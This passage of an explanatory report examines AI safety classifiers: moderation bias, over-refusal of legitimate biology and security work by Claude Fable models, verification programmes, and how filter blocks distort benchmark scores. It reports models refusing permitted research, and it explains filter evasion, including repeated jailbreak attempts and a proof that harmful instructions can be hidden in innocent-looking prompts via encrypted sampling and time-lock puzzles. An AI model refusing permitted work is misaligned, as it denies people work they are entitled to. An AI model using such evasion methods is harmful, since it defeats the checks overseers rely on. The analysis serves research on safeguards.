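The scoring service and human raters also disagreed about whether dialect affected toxicity. The researchers gave the models tweets to continue and counted how often the service rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. For the unfiltered model, this happened after 72% of tweets in African-American English and 59% of the others. With the strictest filtering, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters, however, found about the same toxicity after both kinds of tweet. They read only 100 texts per combination of model and dialect, too few to detect a small difference, but the scoring service probably caused much of the gap. Anyone who used that service as an output filter would have blocked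 more harmless replies to speakers of African-American English.

### Five commercial services

Researchers had known about these biases for years when Hartmann's team tested whether commercial services still had them. Between March and August 2024, the team sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. Websites use such services mainly to check what people post, but according to the paper, OpenAI's service is also ChatGPT's hate-speech filter.

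The table shows results on two of the four test sets. Civil Comments contains longer comments, averaging 48 words, and HateXplain contains short posts.

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed | Harmless short posts flagged | Hateful short posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
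| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |

These rates are much higher than a website would see on ordinary traffic, because test sets for hate speech contain many difficult cases. The rates also vary so much between test sets that a single value of f describes a service poorly. Perspective flagged 3% of one set of harmless texts and 42% of another.

A classifier can wrongly flag most of the harmless sentences about a particular group. ToxiGen, a partly machine-written test set, includes 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

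A high rate for one group might only mean that the test sentences about that group are harder to classify. So Hartmann and colleagues also compared pairs of sentences that differed only in whether one word named a minority or the corresponding majority. They built 25,738 pairs from simple templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. Words for gay people raised a sentence's hate-speech score by an average of 0.24, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. Words for Latin Americans usually scored slightly lower than words for white people.

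OpenAI's service reacted least to the swaps and Amazon's most, particularly to words for Muslims and Jews. Amazon's was still one of the two most consistent performers overall, so a customer who chose by overall accuracy could easily have picked a service whose mistakes disproportionately affected a few groups.

Two of the researchers also read through 928 mistaken flags to work out what had caused them.

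| Apparent cause | Share of each service's mistaken flags |
|---|---|
| Descriptive statements | 9% to 35% |
| Neutral sentences that mention a group | 6% to 27% |
| Replies that oppose hate speech | 6% to 9% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the people they target | 0% to 10% |
| Dialect | 1% to 7% |

These are shares of the mistakes, not error rates. Dialect may account for few mistakes only because the test sets contain little of it. The researchers also thought 2% to 13% of the supposedly mistaken flags were correct, so errors in the test labels make the services look somewhat worse than they are.

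Classifiers that rely on particular words miss hateful text as well as flagging harmless text. On ToxiGen, where much of the hate speech is implied, Perspective flagged only 1% of harmless sentences but missed 75% of hateful ones. A gay user of a website could find harmless posts about being gay blocked while veiled insults got through.

The audit used English text. Hartmann and colleagues mention research that often finds automated moderation performs worse in other languages, including Hindi and Arabic, than in English. They also describe an earlier test by Mahomed and colleagues that was closer to output filtering. Mahomed and colleagues had GPT write 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television shows, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial share of them, with more flagged in some genres than others. People who write fiction with a model are therefore also likely to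 see an above-average false-positive rate, since plots often involve crime and violence.

### Biologists and Fable 5.1

The most detailed figures for biology come from LatchBio, a company that sells software for biological research. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, LatchBio tested the model on its full set of benchmarks, in 10,552 runs where the model worked as an agent on a research task. The company has a commercial interest in models that will do biology, but its account is useful because it describes which tasks the safeguards stopped.

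They stopped every one of the long tasks, nearly all tasks on the biosecurity benchmark, and 93 of 100 on one benchmark about developing drugs. Within the rest, the outcome depended on the subject:

| Usually or always refused | Seldom or never refused |
|---|---|
| How viruses escape immunity | Chromatin (packaged DNA) in zebrafish |
| Resistance to antimicrobial drugs | Differences between treatments in mice |
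| How pathogens adapt to a host | Writing scripts to clean up data |
| How human gene variants affect drug response | Counting genetic differences from a reference |
| Extra or missing gene copies in human disease | Choosing a statistical test for gene activity |

Many of the refusals LatchBio counted were deliberate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that questions about research and development in the life sciences would still go to its Opus models. But the refusals don't match that description very well. Comparing treatments in mice is also research and development, and Fable 5.1 never refused tasks on model organisms. A clinical geneticist trying to predict how patients will respond to a drug had much more trouble, though that work doesn't seem more dangerous.

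Refusal rates also depended on the agent's harness, the program that gives the model instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. LatchBio used two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and Pi. Fable 5.1 refused more often with Pi on every benchmark where LatchBio compared the two. On SpatialBench-Verified, it refused 49.3% of the time with Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code.

The biology was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from something else the harness changes, such as the wording of the instructions or how much raw data the model prints. More suspicious-looking text from Pi doesn't fully explain the difference, because with the older Opus 5, Claude Code produced more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. A laboratory that measures its refusal rate with one harness can't assume the rate will hold with another harness or a new model.

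Blocks also came at different stages. On biosecurity tasks, most came almost instantly, which suggests that a classifier had reacted to the request. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work. By then, the median interrupted run had produced about 1,900 tokens of output and 500 of reasoning, and had run four commands. In 40% of these interrupted runs, the model had opened a file in a format that biologists use for single-cell data, so the data may have triggered the block. Scientists can reword a request that is blocked at once, but rewording won't help if the data triggered the block. LatchBio recommends turning on fallback so that another model can continue the work.

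### Access for verified professionals

Developers mainly respond to these complaints by checking who the user is and relaxing the filter for those who pass. This can work because the likelihood that a flagged request is harmful depends on who sent it.

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of malicious requests for help with attack code and 20% of legitimate ones. If one in 20 such requests from the general public is malicious, the classifier makes four mistaken blocks for every correct one. If verifying users reduces the malicious share to one in 2,000, the ratio rises to about 420 to one, and blocking achieves very little. A passport or professional accreditation can be used for this verification because it is harder to fake than a stated purpose.

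Verification suits biologists and penetration testers (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) because they have employers, certificates and a recognised need. It doesn't help people whose posts are blocked for containing the word "gay" or for being in a particular dialect, so fixing those mistakes requires a better classifier.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". With Fable 5.1, the company began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities and expected its cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session. Part of that expected reduction came from permitting more kinds of work, not from judging requests more accurately. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still went to Opus models.

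For professionals who need more, the programme has had three tiers since October 2026, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
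| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of expertise. For example, a small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a recent test report, client reference or statement of work. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

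The conditions are strict because a criminal who steals a verified account, or an employee who misuses one, gets a strong model with a weaker filter. Vetting had already proved a weak point with Anthropic's own contractors.

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organisations, and their research purpose must fit their institutional mission. They need a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who monitors access. They must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and cover OpenAI's costs if a breach of the terms leads to third-party claims. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes an arrangement for selected institutions, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

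### The price of verification

Delay is the most obvious objection, and biologists have waited longest. The Decoder reported in June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, that Anthropic was planning an access programme for biology. In August, Anthropic was still limiting biologists and chemists to Opus models. When Fable 5.1 came out, about twelve weeks after Fable 5, the company had enrolled the programme's first participants and said it expected to open enrolment to other scientists soon. Claude Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, was then available only to a set of organisations in the United States, so a vaccine researcher in Brazil could not get it, whatever their credentials.

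Security teams can apply for verification more easily, but they may need help at short notice. A company that discovers a break-in on Monday and applies that day might hear back on Wednesday, if Anthropic meets its two-day target. Hugging Face, which turned to an open Chinese model while responding to a hack, would probably not have waited. Verification works much better for teams that apply before anything goes wrong. Reviews for Red Team Access were already taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

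The identity checks exclude some people with good reasons for their requests. A freelance penetration tester can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover most of their work. An independent biologist can't use OpenAI's programme at all. Some security researchers publish under pseudonyms and would rather not send a company their passport. Developers probably can't avoid this problem entirely, because evidence that is easy for an honest stranger to provide is usually easy for a dishonest one too. Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But the result favours people at established institutions.

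The third objection is that Anthropic requires participants in its cyber programme to let it retain their data, except data from the internal work of organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. A security team's retained data could include a list of unfixed vulnerabilities in its employer's systems.

Retention also applies to users who aren't verified. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days for everyone who uses a Fable or Mythos model, unless they qualify for a temporary exemption. The company says this is because some misuse is visible only across many requests, so a classifier that judges one exchange at a time can't detect it. That reason is sound, and it is stronger for people who face a weaker filter. Anthropic says it logs all access to the retained data and deletes the data after 30 days, unless its safety systems have flagged it or the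 law requires the company to keep it. It is also introducing a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls. This would remove much of the objection for large companies, but an individual researcher is unlikely to have such infrastructure.

Anthropic warns that even verified users may run into refusals and blocks on permitted work. Working for clients requires separate approval for each service, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In its developer console, an organisation that exceeds its tier's user limit loses this access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

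## How does filtering change benchmark scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. If a safety classifier blocks some of the questions, the tester can't see how the model would have done on them and has to decide how to count them. For Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, that decision changed the score on one science test from 93% to 56%.

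Classifiers block questions by subject and wording, so the remaining questions aren't a fair sample of the test. A model may be much better at chemistry than at contract law, so its score can depend on which questions are blocked. A tester can correct for this if the model answers some questions in every subject. If it answers no virology questions, the tester has no data on which to base a correction for that subject.

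Classifiers that read the answer can cause a worse problem because they may block correct answers more often than mistakes. A correct, detailed answer about a toxin, for example, probably looks more dangerous than a vague, wrong one. If this happens, the blocked answers' scores are "missing not at random", the statistical term for data where the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself.

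### Three scores and their bounds

Suppose a filter blocks 20 of the 100 questions on a test, so the share of questions blocked is q = 20%. The model gets 72 of the other 80 right, for an accuracy of a = 90%. A weaker fallback model answers the 20 blocked questions and gets 12 right, for an accuracy of w = 60%.

| Score | Formula | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions only | a | 90% | The model's ability on whatever the filter lets through |
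| Blocks counted as failures | (1 − q)a | 72% | What users get without fallback |
| Fallback answers included | (1 − q)a + qw | 84% | What users get from the two models together |

The model's score without any filter would be (1 − q)a + qb, where b is its unknown accuracy on the blocked questions. Since b can be anything from 0 to 1, the unfiltered score lies between

(1 − q)a and (1 − q)a + q,

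or between 72% and 92% in the example. The distance between these bounds is always q. If the stronger model would have done at least as well on the blocked questions as the fallback model did, the lower bound rises to the fallback score, 84%.

Some testers publish only q and the fallback score, F. The unfiltered score is then F + q(b − w), which could be anywhere from F − q to F + q.

The bounds are useless when the filter blocks everything. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form. Fable 5's cyber classifiers block this task, so Anthropic reported no separate result for Fable 5. The model would have no answered questions to score. Counting blocks as failures would give 0%, and the fallback score would be that of Claude Opus 4.8.

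### Fable 5 in June 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks across the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and received the top score of 64.9. Most of the fallbacks were on science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of real-world office work.

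Vals AI, another testing company, also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that it did so because Fable 5 refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI then rescored the results, counting refusals as failures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Yet its score on the company's overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

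GPQA could fall by 37.6 points while the Vals Index fell by only 0.22 because an index averages several tests, and the filter affected some subjects far more than others. If GPQA were one of ten equally weighted tests, its drop would lower the average by 3.8 points, so it could have had little or no weight in the Vals Index. A law firm can use the index to estimate roughly how Fable 5 will perform, but it would badly mislead a biologist.

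The two GPQA scores also imply that between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions were diverted to Opus 4.8. Its correct answers account for the 37.6-point difference between the scores, so it must have handled at least that share. Fable 5 got 55.56% right on its own, which leaves at most 44.4% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore correctly answered at least 89% of the questions it wasn't blocked from answering. Its rank of 94th was due to the blocks and had little to do with its grasp of science. Because GPQA is multiple-choice, even random guessing on the blocked questions would have scored better than refusing.

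Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5, the same model without these safeguards, at 94.1% on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's fallback score was within a point of that, a difference smaller than its margin of error. The test is easy for both models, so replacing one with the other barely changes the score.

### The same model with and without the filter

Mythos 5 provides a more direct way to measure a filter's effect, because Anthropic ran some tests on both versions.

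| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

Only Terminal-Bench shows much of a loss. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts there, so the overall loss of 3.7 points equals about 18 points on those attempts (3.7/0.209). That is more than three times Mythos 5's average lead over Opus 4.8. Perhaps the filter flags the tasks where the stronger model's advantage is largest, or perhaps Opus 4.8 does badly when it takes over a task partway through. Chance may also have contributed. If all 445 attempts by each version were independent, two equally good models would differ by 3.7 points or more about one time in nine. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both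 versions attempted the same 89 tasks.

Comparing scores from different testers is much less reliable. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Anthropic reported 59.0% for Mythos 5, and Artificial Analysis reported 53% for Fable 5. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of questions, so the filter could explain the whole six-point gap only if Opus 4.8 scored 67 points lower on those questions than Mythos 5 would have. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two organisations run the test, since Artificial Analysis also scored Opus 4.8 about four points lower than Anthropic did.

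### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long professional tasks with checkable results. The Batch reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on those Opus 4.8 took over.

The 5.2-point difference may not be the filter's effect on the diverted tasks, because it compares pass rates on different tasks. If the diverted tasks were harder, Fable 5 might also have passed only 17.6% of them, and the filter would have had no effect on the pass rate. If they were easier, Fable 5 might have passed 30%, and the filter would have lowered the pass rate on them by about 12 points.

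The diverted tasks seem to have been about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the rest. It scored 23.8% in the comparison on untouched tasks and 24.0% in the one on all tasks. If the first comparison covers exactly the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, GPT-5.5 must have passed 24% or 25% of the diverted ones. That makes 5.2 points a plausible estimate, though a task that is easy for one model may be hard for another.

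The sample is also small. The public version of the test now has 147 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. If the June evaluation used about that many, 35% would be about 51 tasks, and 5.2 points would be fewer than three of those 51.

The published figures are also inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the combined pass rate should be 21.0%, but The Batch reports 22.0%, which would imply that only about 15% were diverted. The 35% may measure something other than the share of tasks in the diverted group.

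### Fable 5.1 in September 2026

For Fable 5.1, Vals AI allowed fallback to both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. It again published scores with and without the assisted tasks, this time with enough counts to calculate separate pass rates for assisted and unassisted tasks. The effect was largest on SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models assisted on 195 of 262 tasks, and that counting those as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. Those scores correspond to 60 and 28 passes, so Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, and 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded.

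| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share assisted by a fallback model | 74.4% | 8.6% |
| Score on unassisted tasks only | 41.8% | 86.5% |
| Score with assisted tasks as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Score with fallback | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Highest possible unfiltered score | 85.1% | 87.6% |

On Terminal-Bench, the bounds on the unfiltered score are fairly close together. On SRE Bench, they run from 10.7% to 85.1%, so we can learn very little about the underlying model from the test. The test is still very informative about the product, because it shows that an engineer who wants help with this kind of work will mostly get it from an Opus model.

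The effect elsewhere was small. The Vals Index fell from 67.87% to 66.85%, and two legal benchmarks lost about a point each.

Anthropic's own table for the release shows a bigger loss on Terminal-Bench. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, and that a footnote attributed the gap to cyber safeguards. The loss in Vals AI's run was at most 2.6 points, since only 7 of its 23 assisted attempts failed and Fable 5.1 would have gained 2.6 points by passing all 7 unaided. The filter may have triggered more often in Anthropic's setup, much as LatchBio's refusal rates depended on the harness.

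### Capability or product

Testers disagree about which score to report because they want to know different things. The Batch distinguishes "pure" evaluations, which try to measure Fable 5 without help from Opus 4.8, from "practical" ones, which include refusals and fallbacks. It argues that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure the model directly, and that an unfiltered score would describe a version the public can't use.

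"Impossible" seems too strong, because Anthropic and its partners can test the Mythos version, and the bounds are narrow wherever few questions are blocked. But the article is right that unfiltered scores can mislead customers. Someone assessing what the model could do if an attacker got past the filter needs the unfiltered score. A business needs a score that matches its own settings. Fallback is off by default in Anthropic's API, so that may well be the score that counts blocked questions as failures.

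The score on only the answered questions is the least useful for ranking models, because each filter leaves a different set of questions. LatchBio had this problem when Fable 5.1 answered just 7 of 100 tasks on its drug-development benchmark. The company said that the small samples and uneven difficulty made it quite hard to compare the model numerically with Opus 5, so it described individual tasks instead. In one, both models identified certain pairs of samples that would distort a result, but only Fable 5.1 excluded them. Such examples help show how Fable 5.1 reasons, but they can't establish how often it does better than Opus 5.

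A tester can avoid most of the dispute by publishing the fallback score, the score with blocks counted as failures, and the share blocked. Readers can calculate everything else from those three numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar request in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, asking for a "hit safeguard %" beside each benchmark result.

Benchmark results also depend on the testing software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains a testing tool called Inspect. AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refused task in Inspect typically scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure. Testers can make refusals raise an error instead, or turn on fallback and have Inspect record which model wrote each response. One of Inspect's built-in agents retries a refused step three times by default, while another never does, so two testers could get different block rates from the same model.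 Inspect also ignores the fallback setting when a tester reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

Some benchmark results are missing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret test questions for 30 days.

Other developers' filters affect scores in the same way. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine biology tasks set by Wintermute's team, so GPT-5.5 could have scored at most 60% on them if blocks counted as failures, regardless of its ability in biology. Rankings often omit how many tasks were blocked. Snorkel AI's more recent leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 38.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 34.2%. It lists cost, running time and tokens for each model, but not the share of tasks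 blocked.

### When the filter changes after the test

A developer can retune a classifier at any time without changing the model, and earlier benchmark scores then no longer reflect the current product. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back in July with a new cyber classifier, users complained that the model had become less capable. paddo writes that the weights were the same but the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

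Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares Fable 5's scores on the company's own benchmarks before and after the new classifier was introduced. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, the score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, which halved Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8. Nearly all the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores for integration work fell by only two points. On APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 in June.

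Retuning a classifier can also raise scores. The 55.56% on GPQA was measured before the August update to the biology classifier, so it probably understates the score users could get after the update. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, although the company kept a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model is more capable in that area.

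Public benchmark figures can't easily confirm this improvement. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens across the Intelligence Index. This isn't directly comparable to June's 8%, which was a share of tasks. Short science questions produce few tokens, so fallback could account for both 8% of tasks and 4% of tokens. The index had also changed since June. Fable 5's score had fallen from 64.9 to 62, so Fable 5.1's score of 66 was a gain of four points rather than one.

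## How do determined attackers change what a filter must do?

Developers often retune a filter because someone has found a way around it. The miss rate m is an average over some collection of harmful exchanges, so it predicts what will get through only if people keep sending similar exchanges. Attackers instead change a blocked request and try again, and a single success may be enough.

### Searching for misses

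If each attempt has an independent probability p of getting past the filter, the formula used earlier for repeated false alarms also gives the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts will probably let at least one through if an attacker makes 1,000, and a program can send that many in an afternoon.

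Real attempts aren't independent. An input classifier gives the same request the same score every time, so sending 1,000 identical copies works no better than sending one. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. If the misses share a cause, like the code words in the earlier example, anyone who discovers it will succeed nearly every time.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker can reuse one across many questions. If a crime requires five different harmful answers and each takes 1,000 attempts on average, the attacker needs about 5,000 attempts in total. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker might need 1,000 attempts for the first answer and only a few more for the other four.

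Account bans help because every failure gives the service a chance to notice the attacker. If the service closes the account after a failed attempt with probability b, the attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / [p + (1 − p)b].

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the filter and a 1% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. If the chance of a ban is 10% per attempt, the attacker's chance falls to 1%. But an attacker with ten accounts and a 9% chance on each has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once, so bans work only if new accounts are hard to get.

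A rate limit slows an attacker down without reducing the number of attempts they need. At 50 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take 20 days, which may give the developer time to spot the pattern and retrain the classifier. Reviewing stored conversations can prevent further harmful answers, though it can't take back those already given. If each success has a 20% chance of being caught, the attacker gets five harmful answers on average before reviewers stop the attack.

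Bans also make false positives more harmful. Suppose a service closes any account that collects ten flags. If the filter has a false-positive rate of 0.05% on a programmer's requests, a programmer who sends 10,000 harmless requests has about a 3% chance of losing the account. If the rate is 30% for a virus researcher, as in the earlier example, the researcher would lose the account after about 33 harmless requests.

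### A proof that some filters must fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, given certain assumptions from cryptography, some models cannot have a perfect classifier, meaning one with no weaknesses for attackers to find.

The paper's main theorem is about a powerful, untrusted model and a filter that reads its prompts. The filter's developer can query the model during training, but the filter can't see inside the model during use. The filter must also run much faster than the model, which is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be made safe. A simple program writes varied, innocent prompts, and the filter must let most of them through.

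Ball and colleagues prove that for any such program there is a model, and a second program, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output but look innocent to the filter. The proof hides the harmful instruction in the random choices behind a text:

1. A program that writes by sampling uses random bits to choose each word. Ball and colleagues design a sampling method that lets anyone who knows the program recover those bits from the finished text.
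2. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that it looks like random bits, then uses those bits to write the prompt. The result reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The encryption key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve.
4. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

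To solve the puzzle, the model must square a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Starting from 2 with n = 77, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can get the same answer faster by using a smaller exponent. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes, and the proof assumes that nobody can skip the squarings without knowing those primes.

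The theorem means that a fast filter must flag the disguised prompts and the innocent ones at almost the same rate, so 1 − m is approximately f. To catch 90% of the disguised prompts, it would have to block about 90% of the innocent ones.

If the model cooperates with the attacker, by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one, even a filter that takes more time to run than the model fails. A separate theorem covers output filters that can read the prompt and use more computation than the model. It defines harm using an "oracle", which represents an answer's real-world consequences and which neither the model nor the filter can consult. In the proof, an answer is harmful because of a puzzle hidden inside it. Ball and colleagues give a more natural example, a complex business plan that saves money by subtly recommending that the business exclude certain clients.

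These theorems prove that unfilterable models exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. The model in the main theorem has to look for puzzles in its prompts and follow the instructions hidden in them, which no developer would intend. An output filter could still catch a recognisably dangerous answer from such a model. The theorems also don't cover filters that read the model's internals, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's probes do. A probe might detect the instruction once the model had decrypted it.

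Ball and colleagues reply that flaws that seem contrived in theory have turned up in practice. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves used such a flaw to steal over $60 million. That is a good reason not to rely on external filters alone for a model that might deliberately help attackers. But the paper's conclusion that external filters can't achieve safety holds only if safety means a guarantee, and a filter can prevent a lot of harm without providing one.

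### Have the assumptions survived 2026?

AI systems produced several results in 2026 that bear on cryptography, and they affect the theorems differently.

| Theorem | Assumption | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast prompt filters fail | Time-lock puzzles based on products of two primes | In doubt |
| Output filters fail | The same puzzles | In doubt |
| Prompt filters fail if the model and attacker share a secret key | One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse | Intact |
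| Prompt filters fail if the model publishes a key | Public-key encryption | Intact if post-quantum encryption is secure |

In October, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a certain logic problem takes exponential time to solve. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation doesn't establish that P equals NP, which would make one-way functions impossible. AI also discovered an attack on the HAWK signature scheme in July, but it doesn't affect the theorems either. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), HAWK was only a proposal, and the attack doesn't transfer even to its relative Falcon.

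The December news matters more. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the US government's post-quantum standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat.

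The statement doesn't name the affected systems, but Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). RSA encryption relies on the same kind of number as the time-lock puzzle. If those numbers are easy to factor, a filter could find the secret primes and take the shortcut, and the proofs for fast prompt filters and output filters would no longer hold. A smaller weakness might only mean that the puzzles need larger primes, although *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

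Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which are candidates for post-quantum security. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with these puzzles, because the proof requires puzzles that look like random bits. If the proofs do fail, that would remove the argument that good filters can't exist for the models in question, but it wouldn't show that such filters do exist.

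### Answering only where models agree

Consensus sampling avoids detection altogether. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose it for harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. It uses k models, at least s of which are assumed to be safe, though nobody needs to know which:

1. The system picks a model at random and has it write an answer.
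2. Every model calculates the probability that it would have written that answer.
3. The system accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains, so the user gets no answer.

An answer that only one model is likely to write rarely reaches the user. With three models and s = 2, for example, if one model would write an answer 300 times in a million and the others 0.1 times each, the system accepts it with a probability of about 0.1%. If the models would write it 20, 30 and 40 times in a million, the probability is 25/30, or 83%.

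Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", and the remaining models can be as malicious as they like. The chance of abstaining is

(1 − Z)^R,

where Z is again the chance that one draw passes. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap, meaning how much of their probability falls on the same answers. The table shows the limits for three models when the two safe ones overlap by 20% and each writes an unsafe answer once in a million times.

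| Maximum number of draws (R) | Chance of no answer, at most | Unsafe answers per million, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 |
| 22 | 10% | 22 |
| 44 | 1% | 44 |

The team tried consensus sampling on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model. Two of the three sources generated images normally, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no tampered images across 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one draw, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

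This was an easy test because the two normal sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. With complete overlap, the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%, and the team's results were close to these, given that they used only 30 prompts. Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long answers. Suppose that at each token, each of two models puts 1% of its probability on words the other never uses, and they otherwise agree. Their overlap on a 500-token answer is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, and the system would nearly always abstain unless it drew hundreds of answers. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a variant that returns one of the rejected answers half the time when all draws have failed. That halves the abstentions, but the returned answers have already failed the test behind the original guarantee.

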